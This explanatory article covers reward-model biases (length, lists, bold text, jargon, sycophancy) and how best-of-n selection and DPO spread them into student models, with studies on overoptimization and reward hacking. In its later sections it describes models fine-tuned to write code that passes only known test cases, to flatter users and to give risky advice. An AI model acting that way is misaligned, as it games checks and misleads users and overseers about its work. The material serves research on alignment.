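Checking whether an answer follows complicated instructions is hard for reward models too. *Rufus-Air* left instruction-following prompts out of that stage of training because it found that its reward model couldn't do this reliably.

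### Length bias since 2023

Researchers noticed early on that language models wrote longer answers after reinforcement learning, but largely dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) identified reward models as the main cause. They trained reward models on three datasets and measured the linear correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

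| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer won | Correlation of score with length | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 | 61.5% |
| Stack | Votes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 70% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 80% |

WebGPT's annotators favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the scores of the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models never became confident about most pairs during training. The models mostly learned pairs in which the longer answer won, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs in which it lost. When the real reasons for a choice are hard to learn, a reward model can still lower its loss a little by relying on length.

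Balancing the data by length was not a reliable solution. After the researchers balanced WebGPT so that length did not predict the preferred answer, the correlation between length and reward disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. Reinforcement learning with the original WebGPT reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, and 98% of the gain in reward came from the extra length.

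Some of the preference for long answers is reasonable. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested GPT-4 as a judge. It chose the original answers over versions with the same text pasted three times in a row, but chose more detailed answers over the originals. They conclude that length helps mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise argues that reward correlates with length partly because longer answers really are more informative.

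Developers have since tried to remove length bias from their training data, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on maths problems, using wrong answers that averaged 184 words and correct answers that averaged 171. They then padded the correct answers to 477 words. An older reward model couldn't distinguish the short correct answers from the wrong ones, but it usually chose the correct answers once they were padded. Several newer models chose the correct answers less often after padding. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward model's labels will favour long answers, and have to test each model.

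### The Flattery, Fluff, and Fog study

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and reward models respond to five features that can mislead the models: length, structure (using lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness.

The researchers needed pairs of answers that differed in one feature and as little else as possible. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. There were 100 pairs per feature. The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from real chatbot users. To test sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and to test vagueness they used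 questions about language-processing research.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs. The examples below come from altered answers to a question about the benefits of exercise.

| Feature added | Example | Reward models chose the altered answer | People chose it | Agreement among annotators |
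|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The same benefits in much longer sentences | 60.1% | 33.7% | 71.9% |
| Structure | A numbered list of benefits | 89.5% | About as often | 80.7% |
| Jargon | "hemodynamic homeostasis" | 47.5% | 20.9% | 77.3% |
| Vagueness | "supports health, and enhances well-being" | About 61% | Much less often | 85.7% |
| Sycophancy | "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 74.1% |

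Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was over 50% for vagueness and jargon but only 12.6% for structure, where people also liked the lists. For sycophancy it was 40.6%, even though the models and people chose the flattering answer at similar rates overall, so they must often have chosen it on different questions.

The average correlation between a feature's presence and an answer being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Adding one of these features made a reward model moderately more likely to choose an answer and made people slightly less likely to.

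Some of the 39.4% average disagreement is noise in the human votes, since the panel had only three people, who often disagreed. The vagueness judgments came from three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was testing. All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so their results are not independent evidence. But random noise in the votes wouldn't explain why the models chose the padded answers nearly twice as often as people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues later reduced the average disagreement to 32.5% with extra training pairs.

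In the same test, three language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, much more often than people or the reward models did. Replacing a reward model with a judge can therefore make this bias worse.

### Imbalances in the comparison data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork preference collection, which the four reward models were trained on. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time.

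A small imbalance like this can have a large effect on labels. A reward model that exactly learns the 65.5% rate at which people chose lists will score a list 0.64 points higher than an otherwise equal answer. If a developer then labels the higher-scoring answer as the better one, lists will win all such comparisons instead of about two-thirds of them.

Imbalance in the training data explains the result for structure better than the results for the other features. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, human choices in the training data correlated with the feature about as much as human choices in the experiment did, so the imbalance in those features alone doesn't explain why reward models chose padded and vague answers so much more often than people did. In real training data, features usually appear together, and a reward model may learn to score a feature highly because it appeared alongside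 something else that people liked.

Imbalances between chosen and rejected answers also vary a lot between datasets. *Rufus-Air* examined three datasets, and the chosen answers were longer on average in each. The gap was largest in Arena Human Preference (1,055 tokens against 624) and smallest in HH-RLHF (79 against 73).

### Human tastes

Some biases in the data come from the people who labelled it. Dubois and colleagues found that their crowd workers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. A reward model that reproduced these choices perfectly would produce labels that also favour long answers and lists.

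In the Flattery study, by contrast, people chose the longer answer only 33.7% of the time, probably because the extra words in that study added nothing, whereas a longer answer usually tells the reader more. Ordinary training pairs include few examples that separate length from content, so a reward model trained on them can easily learn to reward both.

Written guidance doesn't necessarily keep a bias out of the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma, Google's language model, chose between answers using the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The conflict was visible only because this reward model had a separate weight for each quality.

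### Values from the pretrained model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Earlier work had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. It found that the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

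A more systematic test used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", relate to individual achievement, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", relate to relationships. The test included 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

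The same difference was present in the underlying language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma chat models gave to each word, using a measure that ignores words neither model would plausibly write. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and in all 21 pairings "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama and "Love" of Gemma. The gap generally grew with model size.

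They then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both of the others with that much data. An existing pair of Llama and Gemma reward models also had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserves some of the original language model and may have preserved its values too.

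These tests mainly used one-word answers, and the effect on rankings of full answers could be smaller. They also compared reward models with each other, not with people, so they don't show which family is closer to human preferences. But two developers with identical human comparisons could still produce different labels because they started from different language models, a source of error with no equivalent in human labels.

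### The case for reward-model labels

Human annotators, unlike reward models, can lose concentration or answer carelessly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because they were incomplete, came from people who failed attention checks, or showed other abnormal behaviour. Dubois and colleagues stopped working with one annotator whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, about what chance would produce. Annotators' standards can also drift, whereas a reward model applies the same standard to every label. Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by including the same type of comparison in most batches, and found little change.

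*AlpacaFarm* was an early attempt to measure how well automatic labels could replace human ones. Its labels came from judges made by prompting GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model in 13 different ways. The judges agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person, and reduced the cost of 1,000 labels from $300 to $12. Like people, they tended to prefer longer answers and answers with lists, choosing them 64% and 63% of the time.

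Dubois and colleagues also measured the two kinds of error separately. For variance, they checked how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source, which was about 35% of the time for people but only 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt. For bias, they compared the majority of four simulated annotations with the majority of four human ones, and GPT-4 differed from people about 33% of the time. GPT-4 was much more consistent than people, but repeating the question would not have brought it much closer to the human majority. Some of the 33% is noise, since two groups of four people would also disagree sometimes.

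Consistency turned out to be useful in training. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning on labels from different sources, and had people compare the results with an OpenAI model called Davinci003:

| Source of the labels | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of labels flipped at random | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
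| People | 55% |

The flipped labels were meant to imitate human inconsistency, and the model trained on them was no better than the starting model. Random errors may average out with enough data, but with 10,000 pairs they harmed training a lot. Human labels gave the best result, even though they were much noisier than GPT-4's.

Later evidence is more favourable to automatic labels, at least for some tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with the human coders more closely than crowd workers did in 11 of 14 social-science papers. The models were sorting texts into categories, however, rather than choosing the better answer.

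In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a language model with 125 million parameters labelled preference pairs to train a student with 1.3 billion. On a combined dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness, the student scored 65.9% with these labels and 64.4% with human ones. It also scored slightly higher with the weak labels on each part separately. However, the scores came from another reward model. If that model shares the labeller's biases, a student that learned them would score higher without giving people better answers.

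## What choosing the top-scoring answer does to errors

When a reward model scores many answers and a developer keeps the best one, that answer's score is usually too high. An answer can reach the top because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both, so keeping the top score selects for overestimates as well as quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item most and so pays too much. Even a reward model that is right on average over all answers will therefore overrate the ones that become labels.

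### The best of sixteen answers

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if quality and errors both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and their true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so if the reward model measured quality perfectly, the kept answer would be on average 1.77 better than the mean.

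Now suppose the score is quality plus random noise of the same size. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the top score is on average 2.50 above the mean. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this is real:

$$\text{expected gain in quality} = (\text{score} - \text{average score}) \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

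Here the fraction is one half. Quality rises by 1.25, and the other 1.25 is noise that happened to favour the winner.

Suppose instead that the error is systematic, and the score is quality plus half of a feature, such as length, that is independent of quality and also has a standard deviation of 1. The scores now have a variance of 1.25, and the top score is on average 1.97 above the mean. Quality accounts for 80% of that, or 1.58, and length for the remaining 0.39. Since length counts only half in the score, the top-scoring answer's length is on average 0.79 standard deviations above the mean.

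By the usual measures, the reward model with the length bias is better than the noisy one. It would rank 85% of random pairs correctly, compared with 75%, and it picks better answers. But a student can't learn the noise, because it has no pattern, whereas the length bias raises the average length by 0.79 standard deviations in every batch of labels. If answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the kept answers average about 240, and about 80% of them are longer than the original average. A student that imitates them will learn to write better and longer answers. If it learns this fully and its answers stay as varied as before, a second round of selection adds another 40 words.

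| Answers sampled | Quality gain with equal noise | Quality gain with the length bias | Rise in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.90 | 1.45 |

Sampling more answers raises quality and length in the same proportion, so increasing $n$ can't improve quality without also adding length. Pairing the best answer with the worst for DPO doubles the differences in both quality and length. With 16 candidates, the chosen answer would be 1.58 standard deviations longer than the rejected one on average.

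Quality never falls in this table. Gao and colleagues point out that with independent, normally distributed noise, selection raises quality by less than it raises the scores, but never lowers it. If quality falls as a developer selects harder, the errors must have some other form.

### How far selection moves the answers

Best-of-n selection can only choose from what the model writes. If a model writes a certain answer with probability $p$, the chance that it appears among 16 samples is at most $16p$. Selection therefore can't make any answer, or any kind of answer, more than 16 times as common. A fault that appears in one answer in 10,000 can appear in at most 16 labels in 10,000, however highly the reward model scores it. Repeated rounds of selection and training weaken this limit, since a second round could multiply the rate by up to 16 again.

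The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes answers from the new distribution, works out how many times more likely each one is than it was under the old distribution, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n selection,

$$\text{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 0.64 nats for 4 answers, 1.84 for 16 and 5.91 for 1,000.

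The formula comes from ranking answers by score. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile among everything the model might write, from 0 to 1. All $n$ samples fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the best one has density $nu^{n-1}$. Selection therefore makes an answer at percentile $u$ about $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The logarithm of this ratio is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ over the selected answers, the logarithm averages $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is the formula.

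Researchers used to treat this formula as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, which are equally likely but have different scores. Selection can at most double the probability of the higher-scoring answer, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

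The bound is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that it is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. With 16 samples and no answer more probable than one in a million, the error is under 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for long answers, but it can be far too high for one-word answers or for sampling at a very low temperature.

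The bound depends only on $n$, so it is the same whether the scorer gives its highest scores to good answers, long answers or answers that come first in the alphabet. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different training methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to improve the model and to over-optimize it.

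### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. This would have taken a very large number of human judgments, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of $n$ answers and scored the picks with the gold model.

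The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the smaller model's own score kept going up. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the initial rise and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ all the benefit has gone. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and then successfully predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

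Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so more selection was possible before answer quality began to fall. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers made little difference to the amount of selection at which quality peaked, although selection improved the larger model's answers less.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops helping. Length did not affect quality in the calculation with 16 answers, but here it eventually makes the answers worse.

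The experiment dates from 2022 and used GPT-3 models. It also can't reveal mistakes that people make, because the researchers defined quality as whatever the gold model preferred.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked and then fell for DPO and similar methods, which train directly on preference pairs. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

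Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from selection is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. There are two limits because there are two ways to run out. Moving the answers by $K$ nats can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of quality. For 16 answers this is 1.92, a little above the 1.77 that a perfect scorer achieves. And $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, so the data can't support a better choice than the best relevant answer among those.

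They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the $n$, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. The peaks for the smallest model closely fitted the square root of $\log M$ ($R^2$ = 0.992). Plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990), so the exact formula remains uncertain, but a straight line in $M$ fitted much worse (0.571). The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

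More comparisons therefore raise the theoretical limit, but slowly. With $p$ = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by only about 10%. The work also implies that an $n$ that suits one reward model can be too high for another trained on less data. The researchers did not train students on the selected answers or test the rule with human preferences.

### When true quality has to fall

Khalaf and colleagues studied when a peak like this must occur. Let $r(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at score percentile $u$. The best of $n$ answers then has an average quality of

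$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $nu^{n-1}$ shifts toward $u$ = 1, so the few answers with the very highest scores matter more and more. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four cases by whether quality rises or falls with score at each end of the range:

| At the lowest scores, quality | At the highest scores, quality | As selection gets stronger, quality |
|---|---|---|
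| Rises with score | Rises with score | Keeps improving |
| Rises with score | Falls with score | Improves, then declines |
| Falls with score | Rises with score | Declines, then improves |
| Falls with score | Falls with score | Declines from the start |

In the second row, the reward model is informative about poor answers but misleading about those it scores highest, so true quality must peak and then fall as the number of answers to choose from grows. The peak can come so early that choosing the higher-scoring of just two answers lowers true quality.

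The published theorem, that $f$ has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, is too general. If $r(u) = u - u^{10} + 0.5u^{100}$, quality rises with score, then falls, then rises again at the very top. The average quality of the best of $n$ answers is then 0.53 at $n = 3$, drops to 0.31 around $n = 50$, and climbs back toward 0.5. The four cases are reliable if $r$ changes direction at most once.

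Even when a reward model is wrong about only a few answers, those answers can make up most of the labels. Suppose its scores are misleading only for the 5% of answers it scores highest. The top-scoring answer comes from that group 19% of the time with 4 candidates, 56% with 16, and 92% with 50. Khalaf and colleagues simulated such a reward model with 60,000 answers to one prompt, making true quality fall as the score rose within the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, a more cautious selection rule gave answers with 10% higher true quality than taking the top score did.

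They also trained very small reward models (44 million parameters) on comparisons labelled by a larger one. In some runs, true quality peaked and then fell. In others, the small model's scores were so misleading that it was best not to select at all.

A developer can't choose a good $n$ from the reward model's scores alone, because those keep rising. The best $n$ is where $f$ stops increasing, which means solving

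$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

and this requires an estimate of $r(u)$. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration, in which a stronger judge or an expensive reward model rates a sample of answers. The sample has to include enough top-scoring answers. If people rate 100 answers picked at random, only about five come from the top 5%, yet that group supplies more than half the labels at $n$ = 16.

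If quality has a single peak as $n$ increases, a developer can also raise $n$ step by step and stop when people's ratings of the kept answers start to fall. But this wouldn't catch the length bias in the calculation with 16 answers, because quality and length both keep rising with $n$ there. A developer has to measure a particular fault separately to find out whether selection spreads it.

### How selection changes the rate of a fault

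*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines training that teaches a model to give similar answers across repeated samples, reworded prompts or different formats. The model usually makes its own labels for this training. Some methods choose them by best-of-n selection, keeping the answer the model is most confident in or grades highest.

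The paper's main theoretical result concerns $\eta(s)$, the share of answers with score $s$ that have a certain fault. If $\eta(s)$ never falls as the score rises, the top-scoring answer is at least as likely to have the fault as an ordinary answer, and sampling more candidates can't make the fault less likely. If $\eta(s)$ never rises with the score, choosing the top-scoring answer can't make the fault more common.

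The proof has three steps:

1. Let $F(t)$ be the chance that one answer scores $t$ or less. The chance that all $k$ independent answers do so is $F(t)^k$, which is never larger than $F(t)$. The top score is therefore at least as likely as a single score to exceed any given value.
2. The selection rule looks only at scores. A kept answer with a score of $s$ is therefore just as likely to have the fault as any other answer with that score, and the fault rate among kept answers is the average of $\eta$ over the top scores.
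3. If $\eta$ never falls, moving the scores up can't lower its average. A larger $k$ moves them up further.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of the answers that score below the median and 40% of those that score above it, or 30% overall. The highest-scoring of four answers comes from the upper half 94% of the time (15 times out of 16), so 39% of the labels contain flattery. Sampling more answers can push this toward 40% but no higher, because selecting among answers in the upper half doesn't change how often they contain flattery. If the share were 30% in both halves, selection would have no effect on flattery.

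The calculation is the same as for $f(n)$, with the rate of a fault in place of quality. It applies to one prompt at a time, so a reward model can make a fault more common on some prompts and less common on others. For example, best-of-n selection would tend to increase agreement with users' false claims on prompts where the reward model scores agreeing answers higher, and reduce it on the rest.

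### Testing models with deliberate faults

To measure the effect in practice, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models to have one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking.** The model learned tricks such as writing code that only works for the known test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment.** The model learned to give risky financial advice, which can lead to harmful answers on unrelated topics.
- **Spurious correlation.** The model learned to treat the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the review was positive.
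- **Sycophancy.** The model saw about 20 examples in which a user correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. The test was whether it would also confirm wrong answers.

The researchers made 108 faulty models from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each faulty model produced labels for new prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those labels and measured the fault again. They tried seven kinds of consistency training. Across all methods and model sizes, reward hacking fell in 111 of 175 runs, emergent misalignment in 115 of 160, spurious correlation in about half, and sycophancy in only 43 of 174.

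Two methods reduced reward hacking the most, by about 50 percentage points. Both train the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue. But in one of the paper's tables, models trained this way scored only 26% to 28% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, so some of the improvement may come from damage to the models.

In one experiment, each faulty model wrote several answers to a prompt, and an ordinary reward model picked the best one for supervised fine-tuning. This was Skywork-Reward-V2, a public model that had no part in creating the fault. As a control, the researchers trained models on a single answer per prompt, without selection, generated by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Both experiments used the same four starting models, with five runs each.

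| Fault | Reward model picked: runs where the fault fell | Average change (percentage points) | No selection: runs where the fault fell | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |

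With the reward model, the drop in reward hacking was not statistically significant (p = 0.263). If selection had no effect, 13 or more of 20 runs would go the same way about 26% of the time. The sycophancy result would be much rarer by chance (p = 0.0004).

That p-value probably makes the sycophancy result look stronger than it is. The test checks only whether sycophancy fell, so a run with no change counts the same as an increase. It also treats the 20 runs as independent, although they come from only four starting models. The average rise was just 1.5 points, in models the researchers had deliberately made sycophantic.

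### What training without selection does

Training a model on its own answers reduced reward hacking about as much in the control, where the answers were not selected, as it did when the reward model selected them. A developer who compared the model only before and after training could easily have credited the reward model with this improvement.

Other experiments in the paper support this. The researchers varied the number of candidate answers from 1 to 16 on Llama-3.1-8B. When the model graded its own answers, training on a single answer reduced reward hacking by 22%, compared with 7% for the best of 16. With the model's confidence as the score, the reduction was 17% for one answer, 20% for the best of four and 10% for the best of 16. These percentages seem to be relative to the starting rate, since the paper reports a 39% reduction in another test that also started at 22.8%.

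Africa and Mani also plotted $\eta$, the share of faulty answers at each score, for three selection methods. In most cases it varied by less than 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores, so selection could have had only a small effect. They cite one curve for reward hacking as an exception that fits their theory and shows selection increasing the fault. But they also say that the top-scoring answers on this curve had the fault less often, which should make selection reduce it. They don't report a curve for the external reward model, so that model's effect on sycophancy remains unexplained.

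They attribute the change without selection to the labels as a whole differing from the model's usual answers. Greedy decoding, for example, produces only the most likely continuation, and fine-tuning on it shifts the model toward that kind of text. The source of the labels also seems to matter, and better answers were not necessarily more useful as labels. Replacing half of the labels with answers from an 8-billion-parameter model without the fault made the reduction in reward hacking larger, while using answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model almost eliminated the reduction.

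The researchers suggest that sycophancy responds differently because it is more uniform. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas the reward hacks varied a lot from answer to answer. A model trained on its own answers would tend to keep a habit that appears in nearly all of them.

Selection seems to matter for sycophancy, which rose on average with four of the five methods that make labels but not in the control. But most of those methods sampled answers at random, while the control used greedy decoding, and that difference could also have affected the result. Only one method showed a statistically significant increase in direct comparisons with the control. Selection can also matter for reward hacking. One method, which generated three answers in different ways and had a separate ranking model choose among them, reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points,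 far more than the control did.

Sycophancy also depended on the starting model. Across the five label-making methods, it rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but was almost unchanged in the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. Reward hacking went in the opposite direction in larger models, increasing in all ten runs with 70 billion parameters, by an average of 23 points. There was only one run for each combination of model and method, and none used the external reward model, but the reversal is large enough that a test on a small model may not show what will happen in a large one.

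## Style habits and reward hacks that reached the student

Sycophancy rose by only 1.5 points when Africa and Mani used a reward model to choose their students' training answers. Other scoring errors have changed students much more. Researchers have traced several of these errors from the scorer to the training data and then to the student's answers, but only some of the experiments labelled data the way a developer with a reward model would. In others, a program filtered the data, or the student's behaviour changed only after a later stage of reinforcement learning.

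### Lists and bold text

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a formatting bias in reward models so that they would know its source. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and deleted the examples that contained bold text or lists. Then they added a small number of answer pairs that were identical except that the chosen answer had the formatting. They trained reward models on the mixture and tested them on 200 new pairs for each kind of formatting, again identical in everything else. An unbiased model should pick the formatted version about half the time.

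| Biased pairs added | Picked the bold version | Picked the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

An addition of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have this effect because nothing else in the data contradicts them. The cleaned dataset had no information about whether people like lists, and the answers in each added pair differed only in format, so the reward model could reduce its loss on those pairs only by scoring formatted answers higher. An ordinary dataset has lists among both the chosen and the rejected answers, so 500 extra pairs would probably matter less there.

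The labelling step was the one developers use. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model scored them, and DPO trained Llama to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Zhang and colleagues did this with four reward models. One was trained on the cleaned data alone, and the other three on that data plus 1.4% extra list pairs, 1.4% extra bold pairs, or both kinds (0.7% bold and 1.4% lists).

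All four students used bold text and lists more often than Llama had at the start, though it already used both a great deal. The reward model with extra bold pairs produced a student that used more bold text, and the one with extra pairs of both kinds produced a student that used more bold text and more lists. Selection alone, without training, also shifted the formatting. As the reward model with both biases picked the best answer from more candidates, the share of picks with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

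The reward model trained on cleaned data also made formatting more common, though the reason is less obvious. It still picked the bold version in 57.5% of 200 pairs, which is only just more than chance would explain. This preference may come from the underlying language model. Zhang and colleagues built their reward models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which writes a lot of bold text, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models can inherit values from the language models they are built on.

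That doesn't explain the lists, because the same reward model showed almost no preference for them in the test. Lists in real answers, unlike those in the test pairs, often come with more detail, so a reward model that favours detail will favour lists too, even if its training data contained none. Whatever the reason, deleting formatted answers from the reward model's training data didn't keep formatting out of the labels. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a two-part reward model that scores format separately.

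### The same habits with ordinary reward models

A reward model can pass on a bias that nobody planted. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used three unmodified public reward models to each label the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. They then trained Gemma-2-9B on the pairs with DPO. This setup is the closest match to what a developer would do.

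| Reward model | Chosen answer was longer | Chosen answer had more bold text | Student's average length (characters) | Student's bold markers per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | – | 1,323 | 14.8 |
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 54.9% | 65.3% | 1,538 | 21.2 |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 63.2% | 67.1% | 1,612 | 18.6 |
| INF (70 billion) | 50.8% | 66.8% | 1,669 | 19.8 |

The two label columns leave out pairs whose answers were equal on that feature, and they may also cover labels for a Llama student that the team trained. All three reward models scored the answer with more bold text higher about two-thirds of the time, and the student's use of bold text rose by 26% to 43%. FsfairX had scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of Zhang and colleagues' test pairs. Its bias was weaker here because real answers also differ in other ways, but still strong enough to change the student.

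INF's labels barely favoured longer answers, yet its student's answers grew by 26%. A developer who checked only how often the longer answer won would have found nothing wrong. Shinoda and colleagues note that DPO commonly makes answers longer, so the training method may have caused some of the growth. Training on the labels also improved Gemma's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, from 48% to between 55% and 59%, although the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, has its own strong preference for formatting.

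The labels can also favour a habit that the student barely picks up. In *BA-DPO* (2026), longer answers and answers with markdown formatting each won roughly 73% of the time in the labels. DPO added 96 tokens to the average answer but changed the rate of markdown by no more than the normal variation between runs. The skew in the labels shows which habits are at risk of spreading, but it poorly predicts how much the student will pick up each one.

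The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting length the most common form of reward hacking and describes answers that grow longer with each iteration of training. Labels that don't come from a reward model can also lead to longer answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a student trained on a GPT-4o judge's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer than one trained on labels that always favored the larger model's answer.

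### One large round or several small ones

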